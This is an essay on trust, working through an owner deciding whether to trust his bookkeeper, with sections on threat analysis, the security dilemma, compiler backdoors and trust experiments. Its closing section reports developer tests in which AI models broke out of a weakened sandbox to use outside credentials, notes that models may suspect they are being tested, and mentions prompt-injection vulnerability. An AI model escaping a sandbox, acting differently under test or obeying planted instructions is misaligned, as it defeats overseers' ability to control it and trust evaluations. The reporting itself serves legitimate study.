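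A trustor can get a better estimate from someone else. Coleman distinguishes several kinds of go-between, two of which help the trustor in different ways. An *adviser*, such as the bookkeeper's referee, offers an opinion and loses only his reputation for good judgement if it is wrong. A *guarantor*, such as Hambros, promises to pay if the trustee doesn't, so the Amsterdam bank, which knew Hambros but not the shipowner, could lend without any opinion of the shipowner. The adviser changes the trustor's estimate, p, while the guarantor takes over most of the potential loss, L. Either way, the trustor has to trust the go-between, and for a different task. The owner needs a referee who is a good judge of bookkeepers, whether or not the referee could keep accounts himself.

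The other way is to look for more evidence. Coleman observes that trustors seek information to move their estimate well above or below the threshold. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that they should stop when further evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it. An owner whose estimate is 0.86 and whose threshold is 0.80 has good reason to keep looking. He has watched her keep the accounts for years, so he probably has little more to learn about her skill, but he knows much less about who might want to pressure her and what they could offer.

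## Threat analysis: judging capability, intention and vulnerability separately

The owner of the furniture firm now wants to know who might put pressure on his bookkeeper and what they could offer her. Intelligence analysts and security engineers routinely ask such questions, often about people and programs they have good reason to fear. They judge capability and intention separately, and security engineers in particular have studied how outsiders get a well-meaning trustee to act against the truster's interests.

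### Singer's formula

The American political scientist J. David Singer wrote down the analysts' method as a formula in *Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958):

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

British and American agencies already thought this way. In 1950, for example, the CIA set out to estimate Soviet capabilities and intentions, and the date by which the Soviet Union might be ready for a general war. *Intelligence Agencies' Threat Assesment on Terrorism-Based Threats*, which examines the attacks of 11 September 2001, still describes the two-factor model as the traditional approach.

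Both of Singer's factors are estimates, so the formula describes what one state believes about another. Because he multiplies them, the threat is zero if either factor is zero. British missiles could destroy American cities, but American governments don't prepare for a British attack, because they think Britain has no wish to launch one.

The formula gives friendly and indifferent states the same score of zero, so it cannot represent good will. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* describes models in which intent ranges from good will to malice. If good will is a positive number and malice a negative one, and intent is multiplied by capability, then greater capability makes a well-disposed agent more useful and an ill-disposed one more dangerous.

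Suppose the owner is deciding how much access to give the bookkeeper. With limited access she would save him £2,000 if she is well disposed and cost him £6,000 if she isn't. With full access the figures are £10,000 and £30,000. The table shows what he can expect on average.

| Chance that she is well disposed | Limited access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | gains £1,200 | gains £6,000 |
| 0.6 | loses £1,200 | loses £6,000 |

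More access helps him in the first row and harms him in the second. The change comes at 0.75, which is also his threshold for trusting her, because he could lose three times as much as he could gain.

The same reversal occurs when two trustors depend on one trustee. Improving the aim of the blue army's drone gives blue soldiers more reason to trust it and red soldiers more reason to fear it. We therefore can't say that capability makes an agent trustworthy without saying whose side the agent is on.

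The owner can sometimes avoid the choice in the table, because the bookkeeper's skill that helps him is a different capability from the access that could hurt him. If the bank lets her prepare payments but not release them, the owner keeps most of the benefit of her skill and would lose much less should she turn out to be dishonest.

### Why capability is usually easier to judge

A state that wants a navy has to spend years building docks, training crews and launching ships, and its rivals can count the ships. Its intentions may be known only to a few people, who can lie about them or quickly change their minds. Analysts with the same evidence can therefore agree about a state's capabilities but disagree about its intentions. Matthew Perl compared American and British assessments from the early Cold War and found that they agreed about what the Soviet Union could do but differed about what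 it intended to do. The Americans inferred its intentions from Communist ideology, while the British considered several things, including how the Soviet government had behaved.

Capability isn't always easier to judge than intention. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American analysts correctly predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had counted troops and weapons, which was a poor guide to how well the Russian army would fight. The capability of small groups is even harder to judge, because they can do great harm with things that leave hardly any trace. The four men who attacked London's transport system in July 2005, for example, used home-made bombs. *Intelligence Agencies' Threat Assesment on Terrorism-Based Threats* concludes that Singer's two factors matter but are not enough for judging terrorist organisations.

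The bookkeeper is more like a navy in this respect. The bank can tell the owner exactly what the bookkeeper's password allows, but the bookkeeper herself may not know how she would answer her lender.

### Should states judge by capability alone?

Some scholars of international relations conclude that states should ignore each other's professed intentions and prepare for what others are able to do. John Mearsheimer's version of this view is called *offensive realism*. According to E-IR, a website on international relations, he assumes that all great powers have some ability to attack, that none can be certain the others won't, and that each wants above all to survive. Mearsheimer infers that a state should become as powerful as it can. He regards this uncertainty as essential to the argument, and says in an interview published in *Conversations in International Relations* that Kenneth Waltz,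 another realist, was wrong to think that states would compete for security without it.

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defends the claim about uncertainty by arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Past behaviour is a good guide only while the same leaders pursue the same goals in much the same circumstances, and a state planning for the next thirty years can't count on that.

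Even if Rosato is right, a state shouldn't necessarily assume the worst. The owner can't be certain of his bookkeeper either, but he only needs to be sure enough. A realist could answer that a state risks its existence, so the chance of good faith has to be extremely high before trusting makes sense. But distrust is risky too, because a state that arms against a peaceful neighbour may frighten it into arming as well, and the two could end up in a war that neither wanted. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*.

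### Kydd's reply

Andrew Kydd modelled the security dilemma as a game in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Each state is either a security seeker, which would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperative neighbour, or an expansionist, which would rather exploit it. Each knows its own type but not the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the game with these payoffs:

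| What happens | Security seeker gets | Expansionist gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It competes, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates, the other competes | −1 | −1 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |

Kydd defines trust as the probability, *t*, that the other side is a security seeker. Suppose two states play once, and security seekers cooperate while expansionists compete. A security seeker expects a payoff of 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from competing, so it should cooperate only if t is above one half. Below this minimum level of trust for these payoffs, two security seekers will compete although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

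Kydd's answer is to have the two states play twice, with smaller stakes the first time. Let *s* be the size of the first round relative to the second. An expansionist gives up *s* by cooperating in the first round, whatever the other side does. Cooperating may fool a security seeker into cooperating in the second round, which is worth 2 to the expansionist, or 2*t* on average. So if *s* is larger than 2*t*, an expansionist loses more by pretending than it can expect to gain, and cooperation in the first round shows that a state is peaceful.

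A security seeker must also be willing to take the risk. By cooperating first it gains s if the other side is peaceful and loses s if it isn't, and it can look forward to 2t from the second round. When t is below one half, it should cooperate as long as

s < 2t / (1 − 2t)

If t is one third, any s between 0.67 and 2 separates the two types. If t is only 0.1, s must lie between 0.20 and 0.25. Kydd is therefore right that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. But the range becomes very narrow as trust falls, and a government that can't measure the other side's trust could easily miss it.

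The argument works because both types lose equally when someone exploits them, but only expansionists give anything up by not exploiting others. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, states more generally that reassurance is possible if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money in randomly matched pairs. The players knew their own type and the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was benign. The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, less than 60 per cent of cooperative first moves came from benign players, compared with nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. Benign pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when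 the first-round stakes were in between.

But they cooperated far less than the model predicts. With the lowest level of initial trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from heads of government, but the laboratory conditions favoured the theory, because the players knew the payoffs and the odds exactly, while real governments have to guess both.

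Kydd's main historical example is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up positions in Europe that an expansionist leader would have kept, and eventually even very suspicious Western observers stopped fearing the Soviet Union. In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato argues instead that each side remained acutely uncertain about the other between 1985 and 1990, and that both therefore kept competing for security. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues had already disputed his general thesis in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

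It is hard to tell whether the West relaxed because it concluded that Gorbachev was peaceful or because his withdrawals reduced what the Soviet army could do. Many of the signals in this literature, such as cutting arms or building purely defensive weapons, also both suggest peaceful intentions and limit the ability to attack. A state that relaxed while its rival's forces stayed the same would be better evidence that beliefs about intentions matter.

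Rewards and punishments make intentions harder to read. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows that if a state reliably rewards cooperation, hostile states have good reason to cooperate too, so cooperation reveals less about a state's intentions. Similarly, if the owner checks every payment, the bookkeeper will probably behave, but he will learn little about what she would do if he stopped.

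### When a weakness supports trust

Analysts sometimes add vulnerability to Singer's two factors, but they usually mean a weakness in the target, such as an unguarded airport. The trustee's own weaknesses also matter, and they don't always make it less trustworthy.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling remarked that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have little reason to trust its promise to repay. Schelling also imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his victim. She would gladly promise not to identify him, but he has no reason to believe her. She can give him one by confessing to something that would ruin her if it became known. He can then safely release her, because he can expose her if she talks.

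Rulers once exchanged hostages for the same reason. Oliver Williamson, who objected to calling calculated risks "trust", studied commercial equivalents in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A customer may put money into equipment that will be worth little if he cancels his order. Williamson noted that a good hostage is valuable to the giver but not to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to keep it.

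Criminals can't take a dishonest partner to court, so they need other safeguards more than most people do. Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) describes how they let each other learn compromising facts, so that each can ruin the other and neither has to rely on the other's good character.

A threat of punishment works only if the trustee sees it as one. Robert Jervis says in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence depends on how severe and how likely the other side thinks the harm would be. In the folk tale, Br'er Rabbit begs his captor not to throw him into the briar patch, which is where he wants to go. An owner makes a similar mistake by threatening to dismiss a bookkeeper who already plans to leave.

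A hostage may create trust or may make it unnecessary. *Terms of Trust*, a paper on making peace step by step, argues that people trying to end conflicts often promote something that only looks like trust, sometimes undermining real trust. In Kydd's sense, the kidnapper doesn't trust his victim, since he thinks she would betray him if she could do so safely, and he relies on her because she can't. Small states often prefer arrangements that depend less on their partners' good will. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, found that most European microstates hedge instead of trusting, for instance by accepting only agreements that they can opt out of.

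### When others can use the weakness

A weakness supports trust only while the trustor, and nobody with other plans, can use it. The criminals' secrets would be just as useful to the police, and if a man's partner can ruin him with a photograph, so can anyone who steals it. The bookkeeper's debt is dangerous because she owes the money to the lender, who can offer to cancel it. If she owed it to the owner instead, she would have one more reason to keep her job.

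An outsider can also turn a capable and willing trustee against the truster by deceiving it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and could name a file for its debugging information. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use, so they gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

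One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write his debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler then overwrote the bills.

The compiler had no bad intention and made no error in its work. Hardy argues that it "serves two masters", the company and the customer, and had no way to keep their authority apart. The customer couldn't have written to the billing file himself, but he could get the compiler to do it. The code had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission, which made it vulnerable by adding to its capability.

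Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy's remedy was to replace names with tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. (Engineers call such a token a "capability", which is a narrower use of the word.) A customer would give the compiler a token for his own file, but he would have no token for the billing file and so couldn't direct the compiler to it.

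Like Tymshare's customer, a fraudster who gets a bookkeeper to pay a false invoice uses someone else's authority to do what he couldn't do himself. AI agents that read messages from strangers while acting for their users are vulnerable to the same trick, and researchers have measured how often it works on them.

In Hardy's story, anyone who read the compiler's code closely enough could have found the problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an attack that leaves no trace in the compiler's source code, the version that people write and read. Thompson, who had helped to create the Unix operating system, first changed a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and secretly added a second password, which only he knew. Anyone who read the source code at this stage would soon have noticed the change.

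So he added a second trick. Programmers use the existing compiler to translate the source code of the next one. Thompson's compiler also detected when it was translating a compiler, and inserted both tricks into the result. He could then delete both tricks from the source code, and each new compiler would still contain them. The login program's source code was clean as well. Even if honest, careful people had written it, the program would still have let Thompson in.

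Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not write entirely yourself. *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022) concludes more modestly that auditing source code is of limited use for finding security flaws. A note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture mentions a partial defence. A programmer can translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to translate the same source code again, and compare the output with what the suspect compiler produces. Under the right conditions, any difference shows that something is wrong. An attacker could still defeat the test by corrupting both compilers in the same way, just as a lender could corrupt two bookkeepers who both owe him money.

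### What security engineers mean by "trusted"

University lecture slides on Hardy's story, also called *The Confused Deputy*, state that the compiler "is trusted to update billing file correctly". As a reader of *On Trust* noted, this means that the compiler can break the system's guarantees, not that anybody thinks highly of it. In the reader's example, an engineer who says "Alice is trusted to guard the cookie jar" means that Alice could leave the jar unguarded. On this reading, "Should I trust him?" means "Should I let him near the jar?"

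"Trusted" in this sense describes the trustor's exposure. The owner's bookkeeper becomes a trusted component when he gives her the password, even if he does so reluctantly and thinks she is a thief. If he takes it back, she is no longer trusted, though his opinion of her may have improved. Another reader makes the same point about the trusted third parties in some cryptographic systems. They are called trusted because users are safe only if they are honest, however likely users think that is.

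This is why security engineers try to have as few trusted components as possible. They do this to limit how many components could do serious damage and to examine those few more thoroughly, not to become more suspicious of them.

The engineers' term "trusted" also needs a qualification, because a component is trusted to provide a particular guarantee. A backup service that stores only encrypted files can lose them but can't read them. In this sense, its customers trust it to preserve their files but not to keep them confidential, whatever they believe about the company that runs it.

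### Good will and the cost of suspicion

Looking for threats shows a trustor how someone could harm him, but he also needs to know how they could help. Percy Cradock, a former chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that the committee preferred threats to opportunities and had a liking for "the dark side of the moon". A committee that exists to warn of attacks can reasonably work that way, but an owner who chose his staff the same way would hire the applicant least able to hurt him, who might also be the least able to help.

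He would also miss the value of good will. A bookkeeper who wishes the firm well may notice that a supplier has charged twice, or stay late when a customer's order goes wrong, though no rule requires it. Her employer can't get this by threatening her, because a threat can enforce only what he thought to demand and can check that she has done.

Suspicion can forfeit the gains from cooperation even when it prevents some betrayals. In Kydd's game, a security seeker that is 90 per cent sure of its neighbour can expect 1.7 from cooperating in a single round and 0.9 from competing. If it competes as a precaution, it gives up nearly half of its expected payoff. If the neighbour is peaceful and reasons the same way, both compete and get nothing.

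The loss can grow, because people who arm themselves out of fear look dangerous to others. This also undermines Singer's multiplication of capability by intent, since analysts who take a rival's weapons as evidence of hostility count the weapons twice. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) cites the explanation of the First World War later given by Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914. In his view, both sides had bought arms before the war, and each took the other's purchases as a sign of hostility. They responded with more arms, alliances and aggressive posturing, which gave each side better reason to fear the other.

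## Experiments and surveys: how people trust and how consistent they are

Coleman's condition specifies when the owner of the furniture firm should trust his bookkeeper, but real owners may not follow it. They may trust people they expect to cheat them, or turn down a good risk because they hate the thought of being cheated. Since the 1990s, economists have looked for both kinds of behaviour by giving strangers small sums of money and watching what they do with it.

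### The trust game

Most of this work uses the *trust game*, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Two strangers get $10 each. The first can send any part of his $10 to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever he sends. The second can then send back any amount, or nothing. In an example from EconPort (2006), an online handbook of experimental economics, the first player sends everything, so the second has $40. If she returns between $10 and $30, both end up at least as well off as they began. The players are anonymous and play only once, so the second can't earn a good reputation by being generous.

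Thirty of the 32 first players sent money. A first player who expected the second player to be purely selfish would have sent nothing, because a selfish second player would keep everything. On average, first players sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, so they lost money by trusting.

Later experiments gave similar results. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications, with more than 23,000 participants in total. On average, first players sent about half of their money, and second players returned a little over a third of what they received. When the experimenters triple the money sent, a first player needs a third of the tripled amount back to break even. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a survey by the economist Colin Camerer that also puts the average return on trust at about zero.

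People therefore take a risk for almost no expected profit. They may be too optimistic about strangers, but they may also be sending some of the money as a gift. In 2004 the economist James Cox tested this by having some pairs play a version in which the second player could send nothing back. First players still sent $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game. On those figures, generosity could account for about 60 per cent of the amount sent in the ordinary game. The exact share is uncertain, since FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2026 replication that reproduced one of Cox's findings but not another. Even so, anyone who uses the amount sent to measure trust has to account for generosity.

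The amounts also depend on how the experimenters run the game. Johnson and Mislin found that people send less when they play against a simulated partner, or when only some randomly chosen players get paid. Their earlier analysis of 84 games, *Cultures of Kindness*, attributed about 40 per cent of the variation in trust between experiments, and 30 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness, to differences in procedure. So if Swedes in one study send more than Kenyans in another, the reason may be a difference in how the two studies were run.

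### Losing to a person and losing to chance

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether people mind losing money to a person more than losing it to bad luck. In their game, the first player could choose $10 each for himself and his partner, or let his partner decide. She could give them $15 each, or take $22 and leave him $8.

The experimenters asked him how likely his partner would have to be to prove trustworthy before he would leave the decision to her, rather than whether he trusted her. If the true proportion of trustworthy partners was at least as high as his answer, her choice counted. Otherwise, he got the safe $10. His answer couldn't change the true proportion, so he had no reason to exaggerate.

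Other participants could win or lose the same amounts, but a marble drawn from a bowl decided the outcome. In one version, the draw also determined how much a second person got, who had no say in it. In all, 145 people took part, 31 of them as first players in the trust game.

The first player could gain $5 or lose $2, so Coleman's threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29. People who depended on the marbles required, on average, a 0.37 chance of gaining when only their own money was at stake, and 0.32 when a second person's was too. People who depended on a partner required 0.54. Someone who cares only about his average result would require 0.54 if being cheated cost him nearly $6, rather than the actual $2. Of the 31 partners, 9 were trustworthy, so trusting them would have roughly broken even.

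Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this reluctance *betrayal aversion*. It fits the view, held by many philosophers, that a person can betray a trustor but a thing can only disappoint one. They admit that people might also dislike giving up control, judging a stranger, or owing their winnings to someone's kindness. They prefer betrayal as the explanation because, in other experiments, employers have paid for the chance to punish workers who accepted a high wage and then shirked. Someone who merely disliked losing control would gain nothing from punishing them. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

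### Trusting people one expects to cheat

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found nearly the opposite. They first told 77 students at Cornell University that a stranger might hand them $5, which would grow to $20, and asked whether they would keep it all or give $10 back. Of these students, 48 chose to give $10 back. The experimenters then sorted the students into two groups, one in which 80 per cent were trustworthy and another in which 46 per cent were, so that they could tell the strangers their true odds of getting money back.

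Seventy-five other students each received $5. They decided whether to give it to a stranger from one of these groups, and whether to bet it on a draw from an urn with the same odds. Either way, they could end up with $10 or nothing.

| Chance of ending up with $10 | Students who trusted the stranger | Students who bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 70 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 46 per cent | 54 per cent | 29 per cent |

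With a 46 per cent chance, the $5 brings back $4.60 on average, so under Coleman's condition the students should keep it. Most did when the bet was on the urn, but more than half gave their money to the stranger. The odds made a clear difference to their betting and a much smaller one to their trust. The fall in trust from 70 to 54 per cent could be due to chance, but a study with about 40 people in each group could easily miss a real effect of that size, so it would be too strong to say that the odds don't matter to people who trust.

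In earlier experiments by Fetchenhauer and Dunning, trustors had to guess how likely others were to return the money. On average, they expected fewer than half to do so, and they wanted about a 62 per cent chance of winning before they would enter a lottery with the same payoffs. About 70 per cent of them still chose to trust.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people are reluctant to show a particular stranger that they distrust him, even when he will never learn who they are. In *Trust Versus Rationality*, they and a colleague go further and attribute much of the trust in such games to a social norm. Generosity could also play a part, because the stranger gets nothing if the trustor keeps the $5, but it seems to explain much less here than in Cox's experiment. In another experiment from the same group, a coin flip replaced the stranger's decision, with the same possible payoffs for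 both people. Only 28 per cent took that bet, compared with 57 per cent who trusted in the ordinary game. Generosity may have mattered more in Cox's experiment because his players could make a small gift, while these students had to risk everything or nothing.

### Can both results be right?

Fetchenhauer and Dunning think so, because participants in the two experiments answered different questions. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, they stated the terms on which they would trust an unspecified person, while at Cornell they already had a partner and had to say yes or no. In another experiment, more than 60 per cent of people trusted when told they already had a partner, but only about 35 per cent did when they would get one only if they decided to trust. Similarly, an owner may announce strict rules about who may have the bank password, then find it awkward to refuse it to the bookkeeper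 in front of him.

Others doubt the way betrayal aversion is measured. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports that people require a lower chance of success when they expect worse prospects. If participants imagine one range of odds for trusting a stranger and another for drawing a marble, their answers could differ even if betrayal didn't bother them. Polipciuc (2022), in *Group identity and betrayal*, reviews these problems and concludes that most studies that keep the odds equal and tell participants so find no significant role for betrayal aversion. She ran two experiments with students, seven months apart, and found betrayal aversion in the first but not the second.

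*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, by Fetchenhauer and his collaborators, describes two more studies with 841 participants in total. The researchers varied the payoffs, matched the perceived odds in the two games, and found no sign of betrayal aversion. People were again more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery. A study of this size by researchers who hadn't already taken a side would help. Betrayal may well hurt, but the evidence that this makes people demand better odds before trusting strangers depends heavily on one way of asking.

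People may also trust when the odds are poor because they aren't thinking about the odds. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, found that expectations influenced trust more when the experimenters drew attention to them and when they were stated as precise probabilities. Their earlier paper, *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, found that trustors concentrate on what they could win or lose and give too little weight to the other person's temptation. An owner who thinks this way would compare the bookkeeper's wages with his accountant's fees without considering what her lender might offer her.

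The guesses are often wrong. In the earlier experiments, trustors expected fewer than half of the others to return the money, but about 80 per cent did. Many of these trustors still trusted strangers more than their pessimistic guesses justified. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports an explanation for the pessimism from Fetchenhauer and colleagues. Someone who trusts a cheat finds out, but someone who refuses to trust an honest person seldom learns that he was wrong, just as the owner hears nothing more about the honest bookkeepers he turned away.

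A defender of the belief view of trust can accept all this. Hieronymi would say that a student who hands over $5 while expecting to lose it has entrusted her money to a stranger without fully trusting him. If so, an experimenter who sees only that she handed over the money can't tell whether she trusts the stranger, and must also ask what she expects. We also don't know how far these results extend to larger sums, since a student who hands over $5 out of politeness might be less willing to hand over her rent money for the same reason.

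### Do people judge ability and good will separately?

The trust game provides little evidence about capability, since anyone can hand back ten dollars, but it does provide some evidence that people care about intentions as such. Polipciuc describes an experiment by Butler and Miller (2018) in which the first player knew that his partner didn't know how her choice would affect him, so she could cost him money but not intentionally. Betrayal aversion then disappeared or even reversed.

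Most research on how people judge ability uses questionnaires. Many cover Mayer and colleagues' three factors: ability, benevolence and integrity. An employee might rate how capable her manager is, how much he cares about her welfare, and whether he has a strong sense of justice. She also answers questions about trust itself, such as whether she would let him decide something important to her.

Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, combined 132 independent samples and found that judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity each predicted trust even when the other two were held constant. For example, if an employee thinks two managers are equally able and principled, she will tend to trust the one she thinks cares about her. The employee's own general tendency to trust people also played a part. Trust predicted taking risks, with a correlation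 of about 0.4, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The three judgements also predicted behaviour to some extent among people who reported the same level of trust.

This supports the view that competence and good will both matter, at least between people who work together. It doesn't show how well people distinguish the two. The ratings of the three factors are strongly correlated, which could mean that able managers also tend to be kind and fair, or that employees who like their manager rate him highly on everything. And when the same employee fills in every part of the questionnaire, her trust in her manager may be the reason she rates him as honest, rather than the result.

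An experimenter can get round this by changing one quality at a time. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, did this with descriptions of robots. Their 798 participants rated a robot, learned something new about how it behaved, and rated it again. The new information changed one of four qualities (reliable, capable, ethical or sincere) for better or worse in one of four scenarios, making 32 conditions. The ratings moved as intended, but reliability and capability moved together, and so did ethics and sincerity. People seemed to be making two judgements, one about how well the robot performs and one about whether it is morally sound.

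Malle and Ullman's questionnaire also lets people answer that a word doesn't fit. Someone can call a vacuum robot reliable and decline to say whether it is sincere, a difference that a single question about trust would hide. The experiment used written descriptions, though, so it shows how people sort information that a researcher has already organized for them. In real life, the owner of a robot that knocks over a vase has to work out whether it is clumsy or badly programmed.

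Neither questionnaire has a scale for vulnerability, or any question about whether someone could pressure the manager or trick the robot into opening the door. An employee who knows about her manager's gambling debts can only express her worry by rating his integrity lower, even if he has never done anything wrong. We therefore know a good deal about how people judge capability and intention, but very little about how well they judge vulnerability.

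### Is an honest person honest everywhere?

When someone returns a lost wallet, people readily conclude that she is honest. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested whether such inferences are sound. Their *Studies in Deceit* (1928) describes how they gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children believed nobody would find out.

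In one classroom test, the researchers collected the children's papers, secretly recorded the answers, and returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. Other children reported their scores in athletic contests after the researchers had seen what they could really do. Some got a box of coins to use in a puzzle and had a chance to steal a few. The researchers also asked questions to which hardly any child could truthfully give the most flattering answer.

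Hartshorne and May found that most children were honest in some situations and dishonest in others. A child who copied answers on one test was quite likely to copy on a similar one, but her copying was a much weaker predictor of whether she would steal a coin. The average correlation between different kinds of test was only about 0.23. They concluded that honesty consists mostly of habits tied to specific situations. If they were right, calling a child honest without naming a situation would mean almost nothing.

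Later psychologists drew a different conclusion from the same data. Roger Burton, in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), reanalysed the more reliable tests and found a common factor that explained more than a third of the variation. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983), in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity*, argued that a single test is a poor measure of a child, just as a single question is a poor exam, because the child may be tired that day, dislike the teacher or fail to notice the chance to cheat. Over many tests, such influences tend to cancel out. In Hartshorne and May's work on helpfulness, for instance, single tests agreed poorly with each other, but their combined score correlated at 0.61 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates.

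The table shows roughly what a correlation of 0.23 implies, assuming that every pair of tests is equally correlated and that scores follow a bell curve. The last column gives the chance that a child in the more honest half on the earlier evidence will also be in the more honest half on the later evidence. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Earlier evidence | What it predicts | Correlation | Chance of being right |
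|---|---|---|---|
| One test | One new test | 0.23 | 57 per cent |
| Average of 9 tests | One new test | 0.41 | 63 per cent |
| Average of 25 tests | One new test | 0.45 | 65 per cent |
| Average of 9 tests | Average of 9 new tests | 0.73 | 76 per cent |

Averaging more of the child's earlier tests soon stops improving the prediction of a single new test. The correlation can't rise above 0.48, the square root of 0.23, because the rest of the result depends on the situation. But the same evidence predicts her average over nine new tests quite well. Hartshorne and May were therefore right that one honest act is a poor guide to the next, even though some children are more honest than others, as their critics argued.

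More recent research treats honesty as a personality trait. Personality psychologists use a questionnaire scale called *Honesty-Humility*, which covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed and conceit. In *Who Lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) compared scores on this scale with behaviour in 16 studies with 5,002 participants. In studies of this kind, people typically roll a die or toss a coin in private and win money if they report a winning result. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they know how often the winning result should come up, so they can estimate how often people with high and low scores lie. The odds of cheating fell by almost half with each step up the scale. Of the other basic traits they examined, only agreeableness was linked to cheating, and it did not help predict cheating once they accounted for Honesty-Humility.

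It is rather surprising that the scale works, since it relies on dishonest people to describe themselves honestly. However, each participant had one chance to cheat, for a small sum, at the expense of a researcher they would never meet. The studies show that the trait predicts that kind of cheating, but not that people who lied about a die would also lie to their friends or steal from an employer.

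### What an unqualified judgement is good for

These findings fit the weaker reading of "George is trustworthy", in which it summarises how he does over many tasks. Someone who says this can be right about George's average and still have little idea what he will do on a particular occasion. The judgement is informative because a person with a better average is safer to trust, but how useful it is depends on what the listener has to decide.

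An insurance company that covers employee theft at a thousand firms can rely on averages. If bookkeepers with good references steal a little less often, it will save money, no matter which of them steal. An employer who leaves a hundred small decisions a month to the same bookkeeper is in a similar position, because one lapse costs little and the rest of her work will reflect her usual standard. An owner who gives her a password that could empty the account is betting a lot on what she will do in one situation. Her general honesty should raise his confidence in her, but by less than he probably thinks. He would learn more from how she has behaved when she had access to someone else's bank account.

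Even that record may not include the situation he fears. Hartshorne and May tempted children with coins and better marks, and Heck and colleagues' participants could win a small prize. Nobody in these experiments owed money to a man who offered to cancel the debt in return for one false payment. Researchers could hardly run such a test on people, because it would be cruel and probably illegal.

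## Tests and incident records: AI agents as trustees and trustors

Developers can run tests of this kind on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the American company Anthropic gave it more than 1,800 tasks in a *sandbox* (a closed-off computing environment) whose barriers the company had deliberately weakened. The model could complete most of the tasks only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

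No employer will ever know as much about a bookkeeper. The owner of the furniture firm would have to give her 1,800 chances to steal, and after the first few she would suspect that she was being tested. Unfortunately, an AI model may also suspect that it is being tested.

### What a developer reports

Anthropic publishes a *system card* with each new model, describing what the model can do and how it behaves. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, covers capability, intention and vulnerability, though not under those names. The table lists some of the card's main conclusions. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

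| Kind of belief | What Anthropic assessed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Could help someone make a known weapon, but not develop a new one |
| Capability | Speeding up Anthropic's own AI research | Far from replacing its researchers; no sustained doubling of the pace |
| Capability | Breaking into computer systems | At least as good as Mythos 5.1 on every reported test; no sign that it can develop new kinds of attack |
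| Intention | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | The risk is low |
| Vulnerability | Following instructions that outsiders plant in its material | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported test of this, though more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances |
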